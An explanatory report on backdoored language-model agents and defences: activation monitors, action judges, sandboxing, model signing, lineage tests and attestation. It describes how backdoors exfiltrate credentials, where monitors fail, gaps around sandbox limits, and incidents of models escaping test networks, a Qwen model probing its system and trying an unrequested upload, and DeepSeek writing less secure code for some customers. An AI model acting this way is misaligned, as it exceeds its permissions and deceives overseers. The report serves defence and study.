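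In tests on chat models with nine kinds of backdoor, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations for eight kinds and 67% for the ninth, with false alarms below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan think the ninth did worse because its trigger words were common in ordinary text, so the method treated them as normal. A date trigger could cause the same problem if the calibration data contains that date. The method also widens the range it treats as normal after each alarm, so a second identical attack could go unnoticed.

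The number of calibration samples matters too. After n − 1 samples, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops to 1% only after about 256,000 samples. The true rate can be much lower. The bound holds only if new inputs resemble the calibration data.

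Boisvert and colleagues got very different results when they tried the method on their backdoored shop and web agents. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. Because it flagged nearly everything, its perfect detection rate means very little.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data. For τ-Bench they used 1,000 samples, mostly of general tool use, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. That mismatch explains less on WebArena, where the 10,000 calibration traces came from the same environment. The small number of samples may have contributed in both cases. A developer could calibrate on a large log of their own agent's work, which would at least match the tasks, but the researchers didn't test this.

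### A good detector may not control the behaviour

A monitor could suppress the suspicious activations and let the agent carry on instead of stopping it. Zhong and Raghunathan propose doing this by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the flagged direction. This works only if that direction helps cause the bad behaviour.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied this question with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x from a large set of directions dⱼ, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

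x ≈ b + Σ hⱼ dⱼ

Here hⱼ is the strength of feature j and b is a constant. The researchers used language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a harmless backdoor, in which certain words make English text continue in French or German. They looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger and inactive on ordinary text and translation requests. They then removed these features on triggered prompts and added them on ordinary ones.

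In a middle layer of the larger model, features from the attention mechanism, the feed-forward block and the model's running representation all detected the French trigger almost perfectly. Removing the features selected from the running representation cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. One attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but removing the features selected with it had no effect, and adding them to ordinary prompts produced French at most 1% of the time.

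Detecting the feature is enough to raise an alarm, but a developer who wants to suppress the behaviour also has to test whether removing the feature stops it, which is hard without a working trigger. Antoun and colleagues also knew the trigger when they selected the features, so their method would not find an unknown backdoor in the same way. They caution that backdoors involving tools may work through other parts of a model.

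### Judging an action against the task

A monitor can also examine the model's output. Some detectors for chat models look for unusual token probabilities, but when Feng and colleagues tried this on agents, they found only small, inconsistent differences, even when the backdoor worked. Checking the proposed action as a whole is more promising, although the same action can be right in one task and malicious in another.

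A monitor needs the user's request and the agent's earlier steps to judge whether an action is suspicious. If a user asks a coding agent to deploy an application, the work can involve uploading a credentials file to the company's own storage. The same upload would be very suspicious if the user had asked for a spelling correction. The monitor may also need information that isn't in the conversation, such as which storage accounts belong to the company.

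*SilentCall* presents a monitor that works in two stages. A small classifier first checks whether the call looks dangerous in itself. If it rates the call as critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the request justifies it. The test used 10,007 shell commands:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
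| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge approved two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. At a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, a job with 200 legitimate calls would still produce three or four false alarms on average, which is a lot if a person has to check each one.

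The detection rates are weaker evidence than they look, because every malicious call was the same upload, to a destination whose name contained an abbreviation of "exfiltration" (stealing data). A real attacker would choose a less revealing name. The false-alarm rates are more informative, because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands.

Boisvert and colleagues first tested two ready-made guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, on their directly poisoned 7-billion-parameter agents. With either one running, the attack still succeeded every time on τ-Bench and about 94% of the time or more on WebArena. They then used three OpenAI models as judges. Each cell gives the share of malicious actions flagged, followed by the share of harmless ones:

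| Judge | WebArena | τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% / 0% | 87.5% / 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% / 0% | 23.1% / 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini was perfect at detecting the backdoor on WebArena but worse than useless on τ-Bench. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that context is critical. A web agent mostly clicks and types, so a call that sends the user's goal to an outside server stands out. A call containing personal details stands out less in customer service.

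But the judges' instructions also differed. The WebArena version listed attempts to send data out, among other things to look for. The τ-Bench version didn't, even though the backdoor sent data out, and that could account for much of the gap. Neither version included checking whether the action served the user's request. The full GPT-5 is the most capable of the three, so its low scores are another reason to suspect the instructions. A judge with better instructions, or one of OpenAI's later models, might do much better on τ-Bench.

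### Limits that work without detection

A developer can also limit what a backdoored agent can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists what a leak requires: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a route for sending data out and someone to receive it. Removing any one prevents the leak. Monitors are meant to detect the trigger's effect, but a developer can remove the secret, the authority or the route without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

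Software outside the model has to enforce such limits. The same paper describes tests of a malicious message that spread between agents built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. Written warnings in the prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best, but running the agents in a disposable sandbox reduced it to zero. Those agents ran on unaltered models. Warnings would probably help even less against a backdoor, because the altered weights determine whether the model follows them. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and it was not enabled in any of the 82 public configurations in a survey.

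Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens a file that contains the trigger, and the model outputs two tool calls. One runs the tests, and the other uploads the developer's cloud credentials to an attacker's server.

| Limit | What happens to the upload | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions: the agent can edit the project and run its tests, but has no general command line | The harness rejects the call | The agent can't install packages or use most developer tools |
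| Isolated execution: the agent works on a copy of the project in a separate virtual machine | The command finds no credentials file | Someone has to set up the machine, and jobs that need other files fail |
| Restricted network: the machine can reach only approved addresses | The connection fails | The agent can't search the web or read most online documentation |
| Credentials kept from the model: a separate program holds them and adds them to approved requests | There is no file to upload | Someone has to build and maintain this program for each service |
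| Confirmation: a person has to approve every upload | The call waits, and the developer refuses it | The agent can't finish such jobs alone |

Each limit has gaps. An agent that can edit and run tests can put the upload inside a test, so narrow permissions don't help much without isolation or a restricted network. Isolation fails if the credentials file is in the project folder, as it often is. With a restricted network, the agent can still send data out through an approved website that accepts uploads from anyone. Even an agent with no network access can leak small amounts of data through text that someone later publishes. In one experiment that the same paper cites, models hid short secrets in ordinary-looking answers.

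Network limits can also fail because of mistakes or software flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a restricted test network through a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied software packages. Anthropic later found six test runs in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left it on. Neither case involved a backdoor, but both show why developers should test a restriction from inside the agent's environment.

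Keeping credentials from the model prevents their theft but not their misuse. If the separate program approves every database request, the agent can still delete the database. The program should therefore allow only the operations the job needs, and the agent should have no write access to the backups.

User confirmation works best when limited to a few irreversible actions, such as uploads, payments and permanent deletions. *SilentCall* notes that users may review every call at first but start approving them automatically as the agent keeps getting things right. The user also needs to see the call itself, because these backdoored agents don't mention it in their replies. When given the same upload and its result, the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

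For the agent fixing a test, removing the credentials and restricting the network would probably give the most protection for the least inconvenience, since the job rarely needs credentials or open network access. An agent that researches topics online needs a much more open network, so keeping secrets out of its reach matters more.

None of these limits would stop a backdoor that makes the agent write exploitable code. The harness has to let a coding agent edit the project, and the vulnerability leaves the sandbox when the developer accepts the change. The developer would have to catch it by reviewing and testing the code.

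## Verifying where weights came from and that they are unchanged

A developer doesn't need to know anything about triggers to check whether a model's files are the ones its maker released. This check gives a nearly certain answer, but it can't show what the maker put in the files.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, for example, and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file. So a developer who has the right hash for a two-terabyte checkpoint can detect a change to any of its weights by hashing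 their copy and comparing 64 characters.

However, an attacker who can replace the weights on a web page can often replace the hash next to them. A digital signature solves this. The publisher computes the signature from the hash using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but an attacker who changes the file can't sign the new hash without the private key.

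### Signing a whole model

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it treats a model's files as one unit. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the current weights with an old chat template, and both signatures would still be valid. The signing program instead computes the hash H of each file f₁ to fₙ and lists them in a manifest:

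M = {(name₁, H(f₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fₙ))}

The signing program signs a manifest, which can cover the model's weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets. The signature goes in a separate file, so the method works with any model format. For very large files, the program can hash pieces separately to save time.

The publisher can sign with an ordinary key or certificate, but the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, warns in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that long-lived keys can leak. The alternative is Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity such as an email address. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make. But an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign as the publisher until someone notices.

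Before loading the model, a user should:

1. decide whose signature to accept;
2. check that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from that identity;
3. compute the hash of every file again and compare it with the manifest.

IBM's instructions for its Granite models follow this pattern. They give the required signer's address and tell users to check that no file has been added, removed or changed. They also set the program to ignore Git's bookkeeping files, which is harmless. Users can exclude other files too, according to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* library, but excluding a chat template or a bundled Python script would leave that file unprotected.

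Suppose a lab signs a coding model and uploads it to a hub. The table shows what happens if a user checks the signature and insists on the lab's identity:

| Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| After signing, someone at the hub edits seven neurons in the weight file | Fails, because the file's hash has changed |
| After signing, someone adds a hidden instruction to the chat template | Fails for the same reason |
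| Before signing, poisoned data gives the model a backdoor | Passes |
| An attacker changes the model and signs it under another name | Fails, but would pass if the user accepted any valid signature |
| An attacker flips bits in memory after the model has loaded | Passes |

In the third case, the lab computed the hashes from weights that already contained the backdoor, so checking the signature can only show that the backdoored model is unchanged.

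A lab's signature also doesn't cover a converted model, such as a volunteer's quantized version, because the conversion changes the file's bytes. The volunteer can sign the new file and refer to the lab's signature, which CoSAI calls signature chaining. But this only records the volunteer's claim to have started from the lab's weights, and doesn't prove that quantization was the only change. A developer who wants to be sure can download the signed original and quantize it themselves.

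Some large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM announced that it signs all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, though it calls the feature experimental. Red Hat labels its *Model Transparency* signing tool a technical preview. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's hub Kaggle that signs models automatically on upload. There seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face or of users who check signatures.

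### Model names that change hands

Developers often load a model from Hugging Face by its account and model name, such as ExampleLab/coder. When an account is deleted, Hugging Face makes its name available again. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, showed that an attacker can register the name and upload a malicious model at the old address. Any program that still loads ExampleLab/coder then downloads the attacker's version.

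A transferred model is riskier because nobody may notice that the original account is gone. Suppose ExampleLab moves a model called coder to a new owner and then deletes its account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If an attacker registers ExampleLab and uploads their own model called coder, the redirect stops and those programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

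Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each platform, the researchers re-registered the name of one of these accounts and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that could be re-registered. Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI, but Unit 42 says anyone who loads models by name alone remains at risk.

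Developers can guard against a swapped model by pinning, which means requesting an exact version. On Hugging Face, each version has a commit identifier, a hash that depends on the repository's contents. An attacker's new repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. Pinning to a label such as "main" doesn't help, because the account's owner can point it to a different version. Developers can also record the SHA-256 hash of each file and check it after downloading, which avoids relying on the hub. Since a pinned model may disappear along with its account, Unit 42 recommends keeping a copy in trusted storage.

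Pinning also protects developers if an attacker adds malicious instructions in a later update, as one of the actors Düzgün found did. It doesn't help developers who choose the wrong model. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes fake organisation accounts with names that match or resemble those of real companies. Checking for the real company's signature would expose these fakes if the company signs its models.

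### Records of a model's ancestry

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, including its base model, training datasets and software. A training attestation is a signed statement of how someone produced the model, for example that a particular process turned specific inputs into a file with a given hash. The developer ralphbean points out in a GitHub issue that both can use the same signed format as an OpenSSF model signature.

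These records are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with complete records can look up which of its models used it. With a bill of materials for Composer 2, customers would also have known about its base model from the start. But a signature on such a record only proves who made the claims in it. A supplier can deliberately leave out a dataset, or list one without knowing that it is poisoned.

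Such records still seem rare in 2026. Even the simplest, Hugging Face's field for naming a model's parent, is optional, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research finding that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. The Kaggle prototype listed bills of materials only as a future plan.

### Testing descent from the weights

A developer may need to check a claim about a model's ancestry without relying on the supplier. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the example of a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular base model and wants to know whether the delivered model came from it.

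Lineage tests work because fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little. Let a and b be lists of weights from the same positions in two models. Their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The measure is close to 1 if one model descends from the other and close to 0 if the two were trained independently, even when they have the same design. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares samples of the weights, so it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. A quantized copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this measure with three others, some of which are harder to disguise.

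On 15 public models with documented ancestry, modelDNA identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with other models, though the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, and in one test its estimates were within 0.011 of the published values. This could help a developer find out whose models are in a merge.

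The lineage tests can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, because the new model doesn't inherit any weights. They are also poor at detecting tampering, because they have to tolerate small changes. If someone edited a model with Lazarus, a lineage test would almost certainly still match it to the original, since the edit changes only seven neurons.

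Most lineage tests are still research tools. Bin Adil and Aamir offer a public scanner, but they say people investigated past disputes ad hoc. When modelDNA came out in July 2026, its reference database contained 37 base models, while Hugging Face hosted nearly three million repositories.

### Proving what a server runs

A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the files, so they can't hash them to check whether the provider substituted a cheaper or altered model. Hardware attestation lets the customer check what the provider's machine loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on processors that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware hashes the software loaded at launch and signs the hash with a key that the customer can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks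 the signature and compares the hash with that of software they trust.

To cover the weights as well, the trusted software must check them against a known hash before loading them. The processor and GPU then protect the weights in memory, so staff who control the rest of the machine can't easily overwrite them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, this protection slows most requests by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for larger models.

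The customer still has to trust the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that cloud companies must protect the hardware from physical attack. In principle, a mathematical proof that the server ran the right model would avoid relying on hardware. But even an efficient system takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce such a proof as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. The proof also applies to a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, which can give different outputs from the version the server runs.

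Large cloud companies sell machines that support attestation, and Apple uses it for its Private Cloud Compute service. But Zhou and colleagues note that customers can use attestation only if the provider offers it. They reviewed seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model ran.

Without the provider's help, customers can only check a hosted model by statistically comparing its outputs with those of the published weights. In mid-2024, researchers compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights, and 11 of the endpoints differed. Quantization could also change the answers, so a difference doesn't show tampering. A backdoored model that behaves normally without its trigger would probably pass this test.

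### Tampering inside the developer's own systems

A signature protects a model only from the moment of signing. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication, so it recommends signing the model after training and again at publication. If the hashes of the two signed versions differ and no recorded step explains why, someone should investigate before release. An attacker with access to the servers could also replace the weights after release. Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, calls this a model swap attack and recommends regularly checking the deployed weights against a reference hash.

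The simplest precaution is to limit who can write to stored checkpoints. The training program needs to save new ones but rarely needs to overwrite old ones, and programs that test or serve the model only need to read them. Whoever can change a checkpoint should not also be able to change its reference hash.

For other changes, a developer can require approval from a second employee, who can check which checkpoint, code and data produced the new weights and whether their hash matches the recorded one. This stops one dishonest employee or one stolen account, but not two people working together. It also fails if an insider slips poisoned examples into an approved dataset. Developers publish little about these controls, so it is hard to say how common they are.

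Banerjee argues that protecting models from alteration deserves the same attention as protecting them from theft. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* made a strong case for preventing theft, but Banerjee knows of no equivalent framework for integrity. The argument is persuasive for agents because someone who alters the original model can affect every agent that runs on it, whereas a thief gets a copy.

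Banerjee considers direct changes to the weights fairly easy to detect, and therefore a lower priority than poisoned training data. Crude sabotage, such as adding random noise to the weights, does make the model's loss jump. But Lazarus and SteerEdit change a model's behaviour with little effect on normal performance, so the loss might not reveal their edits. Comparing hashes would reveal them if the developer had stored a trustworthy hash before the edit.

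To check for poisoned data, Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. If the set contains the trigger, the model may produce the payload. This would take a lot of compute for a large model, and it works only if nobody has removed the poisoned examples from the stored data since training.

### If the original developer is the attacker

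A developer who plants a backdoor can still sign the model, so a valid signature from Moonshot would not reassure someone who worries that Moonshot might have put a backdoor in Kimi K2.5. This is a serious limitation of signing, because a model's original developer has more opportunity than anyone else to hide something in it.

The signature does narrow down who could be responsible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that many people often handle an open-weight model, which makes it easier for one of them to add a backdoor and harder to establish who did. If everyone in the chain signs their version, investigators can test each one. A backdoor already in the signed base model can't have come from the company that fine-tuned it later. The base model's developer also can't plausibly blame the hub, unless someone stole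 the developer's signing key.

A developer that signs a backdoored model may be a victim of poisoned web text or a dishonest employee, and the signature doesn't show whether the developer planted the backdoor deliberately. A signature from an anonymous account doesn't identify the owner, who can simply abandon the account. The threat of being identified is also a weak deterrent while backdoors are so hard to find. It probably matters most to an established company, which would lose customers if someone found a backdoor in a model it had signed.

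## Tampering found in practice and the rules for third-party models

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. All the weight-level attacks described so far came from researchers or from companies demonstrating a risk. Real attackers have mostly used simpler methods, such as putting malicious code in model files or altering other parts of an upload.

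| Kind of tampering | Found in use | Demonstrated by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in model files | Yes, repeatedly since at least 2024 | Yes |
| Altered or impersonating uploads | Yes, including altered chat templates and fake company accounts | Yes, including PoisonGPT and Unit 42's re-registered account names |
| Backdoors in the weights | No confirmed case in a widely used model | Yes, including ProjectDiscovery's model that leaked credentials through Codex |

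In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code in their files. Loading one of them gave a remote machine control of the user's computer. That machine was on a research network, so JFrog thought the uploader might have been a researcher. A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged, and thought they looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack. Counts of malicious models therefore somewhat overstate the number of real attacks. A clearer case of a real attack came in 2026, when Düzgün found chat templates altered by two actors, one of whom was spreading malware.

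None of these attackers needed to change what the model had learned. As long as these simpler methods work, most criminals have little reason to train a backdoor that may fail in the victim's harness. A backdoor in the weights is more attractive to someone who wants long-term access to a well-defended target.

### What the lack of a confirmed case shows

Suppose someone puts the chance that a certain popular model has a backdoor at p, and thinks that the public would have learned of such a backdoor by now with probability d. If there has been no report, the chance falls to

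p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 10% and d is 90%, the result is about 1%. If d is only 20%, the result is 8%, so the lack of a report lowers it only slightly from 10%.

The value of d depends on the backdoor. If a popular model often sent files to a strange address, somebody would probably notice the traffic. But a backdoor that responds only to one company's internal file paths might never fire while anyone was looking for it. The public record is therefore decent evidence against backdoors that fire often in popular models, but very weak evidence against targeted ones.

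It is weaker still for obscure models. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, most of them uploaded by individuals. Some have been downloaded millions of times, and their users expect the weights to differ from the originals.

### Less secure code for some customers

Some models behave differently on certain subjects, and it isn't clear why. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

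The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan, which were irrelevant to the task and shouldn't have affected the code. They sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, which gave 30,250 responses. The team ran the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the responses. Another language model rated the security of each response from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). On 85 responses that a person had also rated, this second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

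R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no description of the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike's figure of an almost 50% increase is relative to the baseline. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about one more vulnerable program in every 12.

The 27.2% figure is based on only 250 responses (50 × 5), 68 of them vulnerable programs, so it is less reliable than the size of the whole study suggests. Even if the true rate were 19% for every description, the highest of the 121 results would probably be around 25% by chance. The pattern across descriptions is better evidence, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The automated judge could also be biased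 if the code names the customer, and 85 human ratings across 121 descriptions are too few to check this.

The refusals are harder to explain by chance. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail in its written reasoning and then refused. Since there was no outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

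CrowdStrike could not determine why the code was insecure, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to follow these rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which could then affect unrelated work. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. The model might also do a worse job when its training pushes it both to help and to refuse.

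The bias also spread to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and that model often showed it more strongly than R1 did. A developer could therefore end up with the bias even when using a model whose original weights came from an American company.

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, also reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Apps that exposed users' secrets to one another were 28% more common when the customer was a democracy group in Hong Kong. Telling the model to write secure code did not close the gap for the US contractor. Luria's company, Hirundo, then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's CCP alignment, and the gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working apps as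 often as the original.

This result supports CrowdStrike's explanation, because removing political training would not obviously remove a separately planted backdoor. But Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result, since the repaired model advertises its work.

A security flaw is equally dangerous to the developer using the code whether or not somebody planned the flaw. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and what else to expect, since a model developer who planted one hidden behaviour may have planted others.

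### The Qwen upload attempt

The case that looks most like a backdoor in an agent became public on October 26, 2026. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, describes a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. People had downloaded the model more than three million times since August, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

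The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use tools, but it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection.

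Cohere put the rate of such behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). A service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could still see up to 100 such calls in that time. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

Cohere also gave the model the start of a command the model had written and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model tried to contact the address where cloud servers get their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal credentials.

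Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own tests in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It restarted the model 64 times from the middle of the upload command, just before the destination. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). A backdoor for stealing data would need to name an address that the attacker controls, so this variation counts against the simplest version of the backdoor theory.

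But both companies' completion tests began after the model had started a command, so they can't show how often it starts an upload nobody asked for, or why. Wes recommends not giving the model broad autonomy while that question is open, which seems sensible. An agent that writes detection rules doesn't need to upload files anyway.

Cohere can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought it was more likely a leftover from training. Judging from the tests, that also seems the better explanation. The model's reinforcement learning may have included tasks that involved checking a network connection or saving files to Alibaba's own cloud. No one has found a trigger, and repeating the same prompt produced normal work, whereas backdoors built by researchers usually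 fire far more reliably. A backdoor designed to fire at random and very rarely would also fit the evidence, but it would be of little use for stealing anything in particular.

### The dispute over Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP had investigated for seven months and received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

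The chairs compare these models to the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. They think models will be harder to replace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

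Much of the chairs' case has nothing to do with tampering. They accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by harvesting their outputs. The joint advisory by US security agencies that they draw on is also about this copying, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) shows. They worry about dependence on cheap models whose terms may later change. They also describe breaches at South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Such an attack misuses a model but doesn't require a tampered one.

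One finding is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The research on backdoors supports this, but it applies to models from any country. The chairs see Chinese developers as different because their government can put pressure on them. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee cited a Chinese law that obliges companies to give public security authorities technical support on request. The same letter cites CrowdStrike's study, which found no evidence of such an order and considered a deliberate attack unlikely. The November report also has a classified annex, so the public can't judge all of the evidence.

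Government tests have found weaknesses in Chinese models, but not backdoors. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that led it away from the user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This susceptibility to prompt injection is a good reason not to give such a model access to both private data and the open web, though newer models have since replaced those CAISI tested.

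The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models spreads vulnerabilities "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The DeepSeek and Qwen findings fit that argument better than they fit a claim of sabotage.

The companies have ordinary reasons for choosing these models. The House committee chairs acknowledged in a letter to DoorDash that the models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

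Open weights also have a security advantage, because outsiders can examine them. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. CrowdStrike could rule out an outside filter, Hirundo could change the weights, and Cohere could run Qwen in a sealed sandbox. Customers of a closed model have to send their data to its provider and usually can't do any of this. A closed model might also have a hidden trigger, which outsiders would be even less likely to find.

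Cohere points out that running a model privately keeps prompts away from its maker but doesn't stop an agent from sending data out through its tools. Developers also can't recall open models. Casper and colleagues contrast them with GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering. If someone found a backdoor in an open model, existing copies would remain in use.

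Signatures and hashes can't protect against a developer who plants the backdoor, but a ban based on country of origin would cover that case. For a defence contractor whose agents handle secrets, avoiding that risk is probably worth paying more. The argument is much weaker for a food delivery company that runs its agent with narrow permissions. A ban would do nothing about poisoned web data or a stranger's altered copy of an American model. It would also be hard to enforce. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), Hugging Face hosted over 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. Many models on the site don't name the model they were derived from, so a contractor would need the proposed bill of materials to know whether it was complying.

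### What the rules ask of developers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act directly covers attacks on third-party models. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on their training data and on "pre-trained components used in training". The Act calls attacks on these components model poisoning. The provider of the finished system is responsible for these measures, so a company that builds a recruitment agent on a downloaded model can't pass the duty on to the model's developer.

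The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. A coding assistant is generally not a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not cover many of the agents that researchers have attacked.

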